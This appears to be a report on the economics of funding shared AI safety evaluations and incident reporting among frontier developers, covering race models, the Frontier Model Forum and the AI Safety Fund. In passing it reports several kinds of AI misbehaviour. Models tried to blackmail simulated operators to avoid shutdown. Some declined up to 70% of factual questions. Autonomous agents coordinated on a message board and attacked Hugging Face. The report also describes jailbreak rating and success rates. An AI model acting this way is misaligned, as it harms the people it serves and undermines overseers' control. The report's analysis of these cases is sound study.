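where x₁ and x₂ are the cost reductions that each company's own research achieves. The term for the rival's research, 2β − 1, is negative when β is below one half. In that case company 2's research harms company 1, because the advantage it gives company 2 in the market outweighs what leaks out. When β is above one half, company 2's research helps company 1.

If the two companies choose their research spending jointly, they consider how each company's research affects the other. They therefore spend more than they would separately when β, the share of the benefit that reaches the rival, is above one half, and less when it is below.

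Any developer can use published evaluation software, so its spillover rate β is close to one, and a joint budget should raise spending on it. Tests that a developer uses only to improve its own product have a low β, and a joint budget could reduce spending on them. Rivals might agree to test less because each had been testing mainly to win customers from the other. However, the model fits safety evaluation only loosely, because it describes research that cuts production costs. A test that prevents a disaster helps every developer even if its details stay secret, so the effective spillover is larger than the amount of shared information suggests.

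### Models of AI races

Models of AI races put safety and competition together. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, assume that each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning is its share of the total performance of all developers. The chance that nobody causes a disaster is

σ = s₁/(1 + s₁) × s₂/(1 + s₂) × … × sₙ/(1 + sₙ)

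where sᵢ is the odds that developer i avoids causing one. The winner collects a prize if there is no disaster, and every developer bears a cost if there is. A developer that spends more on safety thus protects its rivals as well, but gives up part of its chance to win.

Using numerical solutions, Jensen and colleagues find that cheaper computing makes two identical developers safer only if θ is smaller than α/β. θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises, while α and β measure how well computing improves safety and performance, respectively. (This β is unrelated to the spillover above.) A very large subsidy to one developer can make disaster extremely unlikely, because that developer can win without neglecting safety, but a small subsidy can raise the risk. Cost sharing could similarly raise the risk if developers put the money they save by avoiding duplicate tests into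 faster development.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also models firms that choose how to divide limited resources between speed and safety, as they race to build AI that can match people across a wide range of mental work. As more firms enter, each shifts resources towards speed. Beyond a certain number, firms keep racing even though the expected value of reaching the goal has become negative. A firm that stayed out would suffer from a catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win, as UChicago News explains in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. The model also offers a reason to cooperate, because rivals should slow down if one firm can credibly commit to spending more on safety.

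Adding competitors does not raise the danger in every model. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players who compete through an unsafe activity that threatens them all if it passes an unknown threshold. Two competitors are enough to create the danger, and adding more makes the players less reckless. The effect of adding competitors therefore depends heavily on how a model links competition to risk.

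Free riding can also slow developers down. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) analyses two firms that each decide whether to release an AI system now or wait and test it privately. If their systems carry the same risks and private tests are imprecise, each may wait to see what happens to the other's customers. If being first brings a large advantage, both may release too early. A common test suite could make waiting for a rival's mistakes less useful, but Choi and colleagues find that more precise testing does not always reduce the danger of a race.

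Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates free riding from the pressure to win. In the model, three labs choose how much computing to put into making AI more capable, while the share for safety stays constant. Each lab bears only a third of the danger that its research adds and improves its chance of a commercial prize by arriving earlier. The labs pass through the dangerous period in 18 months when they race, compared with 69 months under a common rule that maximises their joint profit.

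| What influences each lab's speed | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| It bears a third of the danger it adds, and speed helps it win | 75% |
| It bears a third of the danger it adds, but speed does not help it win | 12% |
| It bears all the danger it adds, and speed helps it win | 33% |
| All labs follow the common rule | 6% |

Removing either influence helps a lot, and removing the prize for speed helps more. The probabilities are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would devote half their computing to research. The contest accounts for 65% of the difference between racing and the common rule, averaged over the two orders in which the influences can be removed, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe starts at 25%.

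Gan's calculations also suggest that labs would offset part of any improvement in safety work by going faster. If safety research became 25% more productive and the labs did not change their speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But the labs would respond by raising the share of computing they use for research from 50% to 61%, and the chance would fall only to 66%. A shared suite that made safety work more productive could lose some of its benefit in the same way.

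### Laboratory experiments

Economists study free riding in the laboratory with a game. In one common version, each of four players receives 20 tokens and may keep them or put them into a common pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to every player, so contributing one costs the giver 0.6 tokens and pays the group 1.6 in total. A player who cares only about money gives nothing. If all four give nothing, each finishes with 20 tokens, instead of the 32 each would have if they all gave everything.

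Players usually give a substantial part of their tokens at first and less in later rounds. Isaac and Walker's *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision* (1988) varied both the number of players and the return on each token, and found that a lower return reduced contributions but a larger group alone did not. In Fehr and Gächter's *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000), contributions rose when players could pay to fine one another.

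These games contain no race, but *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes an experiment that does. Paired participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice one and a half. After five rounds, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Unsafe choices raised a player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

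The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but they found no significant difference. Attitudes to risk did not predict unsafe choices either. The rival's previous choice was a better predictor. In an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high after the rival had made one. Players who were behind also tended to choose unsafe development more often, though the statistical evidence was weaker.

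This is better evidence about competitive pressure than about free riding, because the risk of a setback falls on the player who creates it and nobody is relying on a rival to provide a shared protection. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which had AI models play the same game, lists the payoffs for a single round: two safe players earn 1.0 each, two unsafe players earn 2.0 each, and when an unsafe player meets a safe one, the unsafe player earns 2.4 and the safe player earns 0.6.

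Unlike the participants in these experiments, frontier developers can sign contracts, inspect one another's payments and shut a defaulter out of future tests. They also have to justify spending to investors, who may not reward a company for being fair to its competitors. Players in the standard game have equal stakes, whereas in the example of A, B and C, who pays depends on how the developers differ. The experiments are therefore evidence only that goodwill by itself may not keep contributions up and that a developer is likely to watch what its rivals do. The share of tokens that students contributed is a poor guide to how much a company would pay.

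## What do developers fund together now, and do they free-ride?

Frontier developers already pay for some safety work together, so their behavior can be compared with the theory of free riding. Their joint cash goes mainly to the Frontier Model Forum and a research fund it manages. They also share test software and computing credits, and two of them have tested each other's models.

### The Frontier Model Forum

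Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. In their joint announcement, published by Google as *Frontier Model Forum*, they promised work on "technical evaluations and benchmarks" and a public library of solutions. In May 2024 the Forum announced that Amazon and Meta were joining, bringing its membership to six.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page lists three conditions for joining. A company must be able to develop or deploy frontier models at scale. It must have a safety record, which includes publishing guidelines for evaluating and reducing risks, supporting outside research and having a review process that can delay or stop a release. It must also take part in the Forum's work and help pay for it for at least three years.

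A company can meet the capability condition for membership even if it trails the leaders by a few months. Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model for this purpose as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. The Forum is a trade association under American tax law, and each member appoints one director to its board.

The membership page gives no price, but the Frontier Model Forum's accounts suggest a flat fee of $500,000 a year. The Forum's tax filing for July 2023 to June 2024, reproduced on Siviq, a website of American non-profits' records, shows that members owed exactly $2 million in dues for that year and that $500,000 of the Forum's income was still outstanding at the end of it. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* gives operating revenue of $2 million for fiscal 2024, when it had four members for most of the year, and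 $3 million for fiscal 2025, when it had six. Both totals come to $500,000 per member. Unequal fees could add up to the same amounts, but a flat fee is the simpler explanation.

The Forum spent only $1.03 million of its first $2 million. About a fifth of that went on lawyers and $165,000 on advertising, and it made no grants. It hired its director in October 2023 and its next employee in March 2024, so the surplus probably reflects a slow start more than a lack of things to pay for. Programmes took 55% to 61% of spending in the two years the annual report covers. At those rates, they would have cost no more than about $1.8 million in fiscal 2025, even if the Forum spent all of its $3 million.

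The Frontier Model Forum has mostly produced guidance. Its *Publications* page lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports up to the end of July 2026, on subjects such as biosafety thresholds and security for AI agents. Members also signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities and threats.

In November 2026 the Forum released a common scale for rating jailbreaks that could help hackers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* describes four scores, which assessors combine into a rating:

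- capability gain, or how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do
- capability scope, or how wide a range of abilities it unlocks
- ease of deployment
- ease of discovery

Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compared the framework to CVSS, the scale security teams use to rank software flaws. The Forum is taking public comments until 21 December 2026 and still has to test whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings.

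Rivals can easily produce a rating scale together because it costs little beyond staff time and becomes more useful to them as other companies adopt it. They therefore lose nothing when a company that hasn't paid uses it. Security experts at the member companies wrote this one, and the Forum's accounts don't include their hours, so the $3 million understates what members contribute. Nobody has published by how much.

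### The AI Safety Fund

The four companies that founded the Frontier Model Forum set up the AI Safety Fund with philanthropic donors in October 2023 to pay for independent research. The donors include Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the McGovern Foundation. The Forum puts the fund at $12 million but does not say how much of that came from the companies.

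The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second, in November 2025. The average grant was about $330,000 in the first round and $470,000 in the second. That left at most $2.8 million, before deducting the cost of running the fund. The remainder is reserved for "narrowly-scoped research projects", according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page.

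The Meridian Institute, an outside non-profit, ran the fund at first. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over. The Forum, whose board consists of developers' representatives, now manages grants for independent tests of developers' models.

The fund has paid for tests that several companies can use. The best known is the Virology Capabilities Test from the research group SecureBio. Its 322 questions, many with original photographs or microscope images, test whether a model can give practical help when a virus experiment goes wrong. SecureBio shares the questions with companies' safety teams, regulators and academic researchers. Another recipient, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats. This is the benchmark the Forum was holding back for a hazard review.

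The $12 million fund would pay for about 30 question sets at $0.4 million each, METR's estimate for the virology test. It would pay for only six human trials at $1.9 million each, the cost of the 2025 novice trial.

Companies outside the fund also benefit from it. xAI is not a member of the Forum or one of the fund's listed donors, but it reported a virology test score in its Grok 4 model card in August 2025. xAI's use of the test did the donors no harm and may have made the public a little safer, but it still counts as free riding if xAI would have paid had access required payment.

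### Sharing outside the Forum

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities best known for measuring the speed of AI hardware, released a shared safety test called AILuminate in December 2024. It covers 12 categories of hazard, including violent crime, child exploitation and weapons of mass destruction. The test has about 24,000 prompts, half for practice and half kept secret by MLCommons as an independent body. Software judges the answers and gives each system one of five grades from Poor to Excellent, and the top grade requires fewer than 0.1% unsafe answers. AILuminate began as a test of single chatbot answers, so it leaves out much of what worries frontier developers, such as an agent that breaks into a network over many steps. MLCommons' members include chip makers and businesses that use AI, so frontier developers do not bear the cost alone.

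Several developers give away test software. Meta released CyberSecEval, which checks whether a model writes insecure code or helps with attacks, in December 2023. Microsoft followed in February 2024 with PyRIT, a tool for automated red teaming. Anthropic's Petri, released in October 2025, uses AI agents to test a model in simulated situations and score its behaviour. OpenAI has published PaperBench and other benchmarks. Governments also give away test software, such as the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect, which is now a common framework for building tests. Each release counts as a contribution in the model of voluntary giving, because rivals can use it without paying.

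Outside companies also run the same tests on competing developers' models. The AI security company Gray Swan writes its own benchmarks, keeps the questions private and publishes the scores. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 17 benchmarks and 78 model reports. In November 2026, attacks seeking help with chemical weapons had a 1.4% chance of succeeding in one attempt against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% against Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that combines four public evaluations with one of the company's own to measure how well models refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones. A developer can use such figures to compare its models with its rivals' without joining a consortium.

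### The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models and published the results. Each used its own tests and switched off some of its outer safeguards so that the other could complete its tests.

Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini for flattery, attempts at self-preservation, help with misuse and interference with oversight, mostly in long simulated scenarios. It concluded that o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as its own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help simulated users with harmful requests. Models from both companies sometimes tried to blackmail their simulated operators when the scenario gave them a strong motive and an easy opportunity.

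OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. They followed a developer's instructions well when a user's request conflicted with those instructions, but they resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. On factual questions, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes.

The exchange gave each company a second opinion without the cost of building another suite. Neither had to hand over its tests, which avoided some of the problems of leaks and training to the test. Neither could free-ride, because each could have refused to test if the other refused. The arrangement resembles Hume's two neighbours draining their meadow, and it gets harder to organise in a larger group. If all six Forum members tested each other in pairs, they would need 15 agreements and 30 sets of tests.

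### The British biosecurity laboratory

The largest recent pledge by rival developers is to a biosecurity lab rather than to evaluation. On 24 October 2026 the UK government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. Google DeepMind plans research collaborations and hopes to provide access to its models, but the announcement gives no value for its contribution.

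The laboratory will first work on detecting biological threats early and developing vaccines and treatments faster. Its findings may later help people write better tests, but the £200 million does not count as spending on a shared evaluation suite.

*UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) points out that the companies are offering credits and access instead of cash. A credit usually costs a company less than its face value. If £1 of credit costs 40p in computing, for example, £200 million of credits would cost £80 million, and less if the laboratory did not use them all. Even £80 million is more than 30 times the Forum's annual revenue. The two companies can evidently make large commitments to a public good, at least when they can pay in their own product and be named alongside a government.

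### What taxpayers and donors pay

The UK AI Security Institute has far more money than the developers' joint bodies. Its *About* page lists £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. In October 2026, HM Treasury announced a further £120 million in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts that to $161 million, which would make £66 million about $89 million. The institute also runs the Alignment Project, a research programme that brings together governments, companies and philanthropists, as Greenberg reported for the technology site Digit.

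The American counterpart has had much less money. Congress allowed up to $10 million in fiscal 2024 for what is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to give the centre a permanent legal basis and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress would still have to provide the money separately. Demand for government testing is likely to grow in the meantime. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reported that the White House had completed a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced American models.

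METR has relied on donations, apart from the access and credits it gets from developers. Its largest early grant, about $17 million, came in 2024 through the Audacious Project, which pools money from several philanthropists.

| Recipient | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Six developers | $3 million in fiscal 2025 |
| AI Safety Fund | Four developers and philanthropic donors | $12 million in total since 2023 |
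| UK AI Security Institute | UK taxpayers | About $89 million a year, before the October 2026 increase |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | US taxpayers | Up to $10 million in fiscal 2024 |
| METR | Philanthropic donors | About $17 million through one programme in 2024 |

The AI Safety Fund comes to about $4 million a year when spread over three years. The Forum's revenue brings the total to $7 million a year, part of it from philanthropists. The UK institute receives about 13 times as much. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the imbalance, because the institute also advises ministers, funds research and studies risks that developers might never pay to examine. Even so, British taxpayers pay for pre-release tests of models that people use worldwide. Governments may also be free-riding on one another, since the United States is home to most of the companies but has spent a fraction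 of what Britain has.

### Signs of free riding

The developers' joint spending is tiny compared with their research budgets. Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta spent $49.3 billion and $43.9 billion on research and development in 2024, and Microsoft spent $32.5 billion in the year to June 2025. The Forum received about $1 from all its members combined for every $42,000 these three companies spent. A $500,000 fee would be 0.004% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue, which was about $13 billion.

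Those research budgets also cover headsets, advertising systems and office software, so comparing the joint spending with them makes it look smaller than it is. A comparison with other safety work is fairer. OpenAI's automated search for universal jailbreaks in its GPT-5.6 models would have cost $0.7 million to $1.4 million at the computing prices assumed earlier. This one type of test on one company's models would have used roughly a quarter to a half of the Forum's annual revenue.

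A small total does not prove that developers free-ride, because the efficient total might also be small. If six members benefit equally, another dollar of joint spending is worthwhile whenever it is worth at least 17 cents to each of them. Outsiders cannot observe how much it is worth to each member, and the members may not have worked it out.

In the model of voluntary giving, total spending stays the same when more developers of the same kind join. The Forum's revenue instead rose by half when its membership rose by half, as it would in a club with a fixed fee. Companies that don't pay can't sit on the board or take part in the members' information-sharing agreement, so the Forum has benefits it can withhold.

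The AI Safety Fund pays mostly for things that non-payers can also use, and it has not grown in the same way. Amazon and Meta are not on its list of supporters, although they belong to the Frontier Model Forum and their safety teams can ask for the virology test. The Forum describes how it will use the remaining money but does not mention a new round of contributions. The contrast fits the theory well, but it rests on two years of accounts and one fund, whose administrator closed halfway through. Amazon and Meta also joined the Forum after the founders set up the fund, and perhaps nobody asked them to contribute.

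Many developers are outside the Forum, including xAI, the French company Mistral AI, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Baidu. All of them can read the Forum's briefs and use Inspect, Petri and PyRIT without paying.

Their absence is weak evidence of free riding, though. The Forum excludes any company that has not published safety guidelines or that lacks a process for stopping a release, even if the company is willing to pay. A Chinese company might also face political objections in both China and the United States if it joined an American trade association that discusses weapons and hacking. Some of the absent companies contribute in another way, by publishing their models' weights, the numerical settings that let anyone run and test the models without negotiating access.

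Public money might also have replaced some private money. In the example of developers A, B and C, A cut its payment by the full amount of a government grant. Developers could similarly be paying less because the UK institute tests their models for free. But most of the developers' joint spending began at about the same time as the institute, in 2023, so there is no earlier period to compare it with.

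### Evidence against simple free riding

Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI have all given away tools of their own, which they would not have done if they cared only about using other people's work. Releasing a tool brings a company some benefit, since it attracts researchers, improves the company's reputation and may make its way of testing the standard one. In theory, contributors give more when they gain something for themselves, but still less than the efficient amount.

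Companies also seem to prefer giving in their own name. In December 2023 OpenAI and Eric Schmidist, the former head of Google, launched a $10 million grant programme for research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. It was almost as large as the AI Safety Fund. Anthropic announced its own funding for outside evaluations in July 2024. A developer that runs its own programme doesn't have to share the choice of subjects or the credit with its rivals, as it would in a common fund.

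Free riding explains why a company avoids paying for a test, but not why a company that has already paid for one keeps it secret, because giving rivals a copy costs almost nothing. There are at least four other possible explanations for why developers have built tests and not released them.

Developers have a reason to keep their tests secret, because a test can reveal what they are worried about, what their next model can do or how their safeguards work. Some secrecy also serves the public. The Frontier Model Forum says its members have discussed a three-tier approach to biology evaluations, in which developers publish some information, share some only with trusted experts and keep the rest private. A desire for secrecy is consistent with the exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic, in which each company ran its own tests and published findings. It does little to explain the size of the AI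 Safety Fund, because donors need not reveal any tests.

Felstead reports that people within the companies worry that working with rivals could draw scrutiny from competition authorities, and argues that this fear may deter them even if it is unfounded. In 2024, Anthropic asked the US government for guidance on what safety coordination the law permits. The Forum's large legal bill in its first year is consistent with such caution, but any new organisation needs lawyers to write its rules. Legal caution might well discourage two rivals from planning tests together. It explains less well why their gifts to a fund that pays universities and non-profits are small, since giving requires little contact between competitors.

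Developers may believe that a shared test would be too general, too slow to change or too easy to train for. The 2025 exchange gives this view some support, because the companies' relative standing depended on the test. OpenAI's reasoning models resisted jailbreaks better than Claude, while Claude made fewer factual mistakes because it declined to answer so often. But these differences are also a reason to pay for a varied set of common tests.

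A developer with its own evaluation team might decline a good shared test suite even if it were free. Its team knows the company's models, can start before a release date is public and can change a test overnight. In-house work also trains staff who are useful for other work.

These explanations can all be true at once, and they call for different responses. More money from reluctant payers would not help much if the real obstacle were a lawyer's advice or a poor test. The following records would help to tell them apart:

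| Explanation | What it predicts | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Free riding | A developer pays more if its rivals must match it, and less when somebody else pays | Each company's payments before and after a matching offer or a new public grant |
| Secrecy | Developers give cash more readily than tests | A list of in-house tests and the reason for withholding each one |
| Legal caution | Joint projects increase after competition authorities approve them | Projects that lawyers stopped, and joint spending before and after official guidance |
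| Doubt about common tests | Developers support tests that have changed decisions about releases | Records of which results led a company to delay or alter a model |
| Preference for in-house work | Developers rebuild tests that they could have had free | Use of free suites, and internal spending on tests of the same risks |

The Forum could easily publish some of this, starting with its fee schedule and the companies' share of the AI Safety Fund. Internal budgets would be harder to obtain and compare, because one company may count an engineer who repairs safeguards as evaluation staff while another counts the same job as product development. The most direct test of free-riding would be for a donor to offer to double the fund if all six members contributed. If members are free-riding, the offer should draw a large response, because a member that refused would lose the other five companies'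 money as well as the donor's. A refusal would suggest doubt about the tests or a preference for in-house work, since giving to the fund exposes no secrets and carries little legal risk.

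## Who pays for sharing incident reports, and why do companies hold back?

A matching donation might bring more money into the AI Safety Fund, but it would do much less for an incident database. Writing an incident report takes some staff time, but the larger burden is the legal and commercial risk, which falls only on the company that files the report.

Suppose writing up an incident costs a developer $20,000, and there is a 10% chance that the report leaks and costs the developer $20 million in lawsuits and lost sales. The expected cost is $2.02 million. If five rivals would each save $1 million by learning from the report, sharing it would leave the six companies almost $3 million better off in total, but the developer would bear all of the cost and get none of the savings. A fund that paid for the writing would cover about 1% of the developer's expected cost. Cutting the chance of a leak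 to 0.5% would lower that cost by $1.9 million.

An agreement to exchange reports could also work. If six developers each had one such incident a year and all reported it, each would receive reports worth $5 million from the other five. But a developer that didn't report its own incident would still receive the others' reports, and a missing report looks the same as a year without incidents.

Reporting an incident can expose a company to investigation, as the break-in at Hugging Face shows. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous agent had attacked it, and five days later OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that OpenAI may have had no legal duty to report this. California's attorney general nevertheless announced an investigation, and members of Congress demanded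 records, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies that volunteer information will face more scrutiny than those that cooperate less. OpenAI's choice was not entirely free, though, because Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack and might have traced it to OpenAI.

OpenAI also let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigate. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a shared message board and 700 had joined the attack. But they could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities as early as May. They also agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or its response. OpenAI was more willing to share what its models did than how its precautions failed, but another developer would need both kinds of information to try to prevent a similar incident.

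### What the existing databases collect

The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, avoids relying on reluctant companies by drawing mostly on published news. Members of the public submit articles, which editors check and group by event. A non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, runs the database with grants, donations and volunteers. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 incidents in the database for 2024, 56% more than for 2023. Some of that increase may reflect more press coverage.

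The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has automated the same approach with its AI incidents monitor, which uses software to find and classify news stories about harms and hazards. The software processes far more articles than volunteers could read, but it can misclassify a story or count one event twice.

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, launched its AI Incident Sharing initiative in October 2024 to collect unpublished cases. Organisations submit reports of attacks on AI systems or failures in them, and MITRE shares anonymised versions with a trusted group of contributors. More than 15 companies, including Microsoft and several banks and security firms, worked on the wider project.

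| Channel | Source of reports | Who pays | Size | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | News articles sent in by the public | Donors and volunteers | More than 1,200 incidents by the end of 2025 | Events that never became public |
| OECD monitor | Automated search of the news | Governments | Thousands of incidents and hazards | Same, plus errors in sorting |
| MITRE's AI Incident Sharing | Organisations that volunteer reports | MITRE and its partners | Not published | Outsiders cannot see the reports |
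| California's reporting portal | Developers and the public | State taxpayers | First summary due from January 2027 | Most near misses |

The first two are public goods because developers can read them without paying, but they contain little beyond what newspapers have already reported. Neither could have recorded the Hugging Face break-in before Hugging Face disclosed it. MITRE's channel is a club that companies can join by contributing a report, which gives them a reason to share.

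In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group linked to the chip maker Nvidia, announced plans for another information-sharing club, the Shared AI Findings Exchange, as Muncaster (2026) reported in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The closest thing to an incident exchange among frontier developers is the voluntary agreement that the Frontier Model Forum's members signed in March 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists the three kinds of information it covers:

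- vulnerabilities in models, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them, including information about who is behind them
- "capabilities of concern", such as the ability to help with biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act autonomously

All three concern what a model can do or what outsiders might do to it. A developer's own mistake, such as a badly isolated test environment, fits none of them neatly. Members might report the Hugging Face break-in as a capability of concern, because it showed what the agents could do, but leave out how the company had set up the test.

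The agreement makes sharing less risky by limiting what recipients may do with the information. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a May 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, warns that sharing quickly loses its value if companies fear a regulator's penalty, a lawsuit or a loss to competitors. It lists nine permitted uses, all for safety or security, including evaluations, safeguards and plans for responding to incidents. For example, a member may use a jailbreak reported by a rival to repair its own model, but not to win the rival's customers. The ban on commercial use would be hard to enforce, because safety staff could draw on what they have read when sales colleagues ask them how the products compare.

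Members of the Frontier Model Forum had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols by February 2026, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*. The Forum also used the agreement to produce guidance and evaluation datasets for biology and hacking prompts that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. It planned a trial with companies outside the Forum, starting with other frontier developers. In May it was still working to expand the arrangement, and sharing so far had been among the six members.

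Outsiders can check almost none of this. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025) judged that details of how members implemented and used the agreement were unclear. The February update explained some of the procedure but didn't include the number of reports, an example of a repaired model, or whether all six members had contributed. One company could have supplied nearly all the reports while the other five mostly read them. Without revealing any jailbreaks, the Forum could publish the number of reports in each category, how many members filed at least one, and the typical delay between discovery and sharing.

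Members also want more legal certainty. In the *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's director asked Congress for guidance on what antitrust and export-control law lets companies share, and on when information they volunteer to government might become public.

### When sharing replaces spending

Even honest sharing might not make anyone safer. Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn analysed this problem in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003). In a simplified version of their model, a company's protection depends on

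x + θy

where x is its own security spending, y is its rival's, and θ is the fraction of the rival's knowledge that the rival passes on. Suppose each of two companies wants the protection that $12 million would buy. Without sharing, each spends $12 million. If both share half of what they learn, each needs to spend only $8 million, because 8 + 0.5 × 8 = 12. Sharing saves them $8 million in total and leaves them exactly as well protected as before.

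In the full model, companies also cut their own spending when they share, but protection can rise or fall, depending on how strongly shared knowledge reduces breaches. Gordon and colleagues also found that companies will not share without a further incentive, because their reports benefit their rivals.

Esther Gal-Or and Anindya Ghose reached a more hopeful result in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (2005). In their model, companies compete for customers, and better security raises demand for their products. Sharing and spending reinforce each other, so a company that shares more also finds it worthwhile to invest more, and so does its rival. The benefits are greater for larger companies and in more competitive industries, where customers see the products as close substitutes.

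The two results differ partly because reports can help the recipient in different ways. If a report contains a finished fix, the recipient can cancel its own search for one. If it reveals a kind of failure that nobody had looked for, each dollar the recipient spends on its own testing may achieve more. Suppose spending $x million on tests is worth 10 ln x million dollars to a developer, so that it spends $10 million. If incident reports raise that value to 15 ln x million dollars, it will spend $15 million.

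A list of jailbreaks with filters that block them is therefore more likely to replace spending, while an account of agents escaping from a test is more likely to add to it. The Forum's members say they exchange jailbreaks, among other things, so some of the benefit may be lower costs rather than safer models. Sharing them would still be worthwhile if members spent the savings on risks nobody was testing for.

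Frontier developers fit Gal-Or and Ghose's description of large companies with similar products, which suggests they should gain a lot from sharing. But the prediction depends on customers rewarding better security more than they punish a company for admitting a failure. It is also of little use for understanding a breach that harms non-customers, as happened to Hugging Face.

### How aviation and banking persuade people to report

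Pilots have been reporting their mistakes to the US Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, pays for the system, but NASA runs it. The FAA tried running a similar programme itself in 1975, but pilots were wary of confessing to an agency that could suspend their licences. NASA removes names and other identifying details before adding a report to a public database. The system has received more than two million reports, with about 100,000 a year in recent years.

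Pilots also get protection from penalties in return for reporting. The FAA may still record a violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspension if the pilot reported the event within 10 days, the violation was inadvertent, and the pilot had no other finding against them in the previous five years. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes. It is worth a great deal to pilots and costs the FAA little money.

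That system protects individuals, so a separate FAA programme is a better model for AI companies. Under it, an airline that discloses its own violation before the agency learns of it, and corrects the cause, can usually avoid a civil penalty. An equivalent for AI might encourage companies to report failed safeguards, but it could also let a careless company avoid punishment by reporting often. The FAA guards against this by requiring a lasting fix, which its inspectors can check. An AI regulator would need staff who could judge whether a developer had fixed its test environment.

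Banks share reports through the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which the industry set up in 1999 after the US government encouraged such bodies. Its roughly 5,000 member firms pay for it, and larger ones pay more. In the mid-2010s, published fees ran from a few hundred dollars a year for a small bank to about $50,000 for the highest level of service. That top fee is a tenth of what each Forum member appears to pay, although the Forum does much more than share information.

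A bank can submit a report to the centre anonymously and mark how widely recipients may pass it on. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits over sharing technical signs of an attack, if they follow its rules. The Act reached its ten-year limit and lapsed at the end of September 2025, and Congress revived it only temporarily that November. It covers signs of cyberattacks, which might include some jailbreaks but would not obviously include a model that deceived its developer.

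Anonymity will protect frontier developers much less than it protects pilots or banks. A report from one of 5,000 firms could have come from almost any of them, but if only six developers share reports, each one reading a rival's report has just five candidates, and a detail about the model or the test may identify the right one. Removing the company's name doesn't help much if the report must also omit everything that would help a rival prevent the same failure. For such a small group, immunity and limits on how reports can be used are likely to matter more than anonymity.

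### What the law requires

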